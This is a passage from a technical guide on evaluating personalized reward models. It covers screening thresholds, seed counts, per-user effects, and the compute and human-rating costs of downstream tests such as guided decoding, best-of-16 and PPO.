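The first step should use a lenient threshold, removing only methods whose accuracy is not clearly above chance. On Personalized RewardBench, a 60% cut-off would have removed InternLM2-1.8B, which came second in both downstream tests. The lenient rule would have kept it, because an accuracy of about 54% is clearly above chance with 2,830 pairs. On Pref-LaMP, the rule would probably have removed PReF, at 51%, but this would have done no harm, because PReF's titles were no better than those of several other methods.

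Three seeds are a minimum. If a method fails in a third of training runs on average, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all succeed. Five runs reduce this to 13%. A team that needs only one working model can be less strict, since it can discard failed runs and deploy a good one, as long as it tests that model before release, but someone recommending the method to others has to report the failures.

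An average gain can also hide losses for some users. One method might improve every user's score by one point, while another improves half of the users' scores by four points and lowers the rest by two. Both raise the average by one point, but the second makes the product worse for half of its users. If the per-user results show this pattern, the team could switch personalisation off for the users it harms. Another easy check, used in the experiment with 64 candidates, is to give each user someone else's fitted parameters. If the scores hardly change, the personal part of the reward model has almost no effect on them.

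### What the tests cost

A rough token count shows how much more a downstream test costs than a benchmark run. The table assumes 1,000 prompts or preference pairs and 200-token responses, and ignores the cost of reading the prompts:

| Test of one reward model | Tokens the policy writes | Tokens the reward model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on preference pairs | 0 | 0.4 million |
| Reward-guided decoding, ten candidates per token | 0.2 million | 2 million |
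| Best-of-16 | 3.2 million, shared by all reward models | 3.2 million |
| PPO with 100,000 sampled responses | 20 million, plus training updates | 20 million |

Guided decoding therefore requires processing about five times as many tokens as the benchmark, and best-of-16 about eight times as many. The figure for guided decoding assumes that the reward model caches its computation for the text so far. If it reprocesses the whole response for every candidate, the count rises from 2 million tokens to about 200 million. The difference in running time is also larger than the token counts suggest, because a policy generates tokens one at a time, while a reward model can process a finished response in one pass.

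For decoding and best-of-N, this gives a direct answer with a modest amount of compute. PPO requires processing about 50 times as much text as the benchmark, even before the training updates, so it makes sense to screen reward models more strictly and test only two or three.

User ratings cost more than the computing for a small decoding test but are still affordable. Balepur and colleagues paid their pilot participants $35 an hour. At that rate, 195 comparisons of three minutes each would cost about $340, and 780 would cost about $1,400. Paying 21 people for 90-minute interviews would cost about $1,100, plus more than 30 hours of the interviewers' time.
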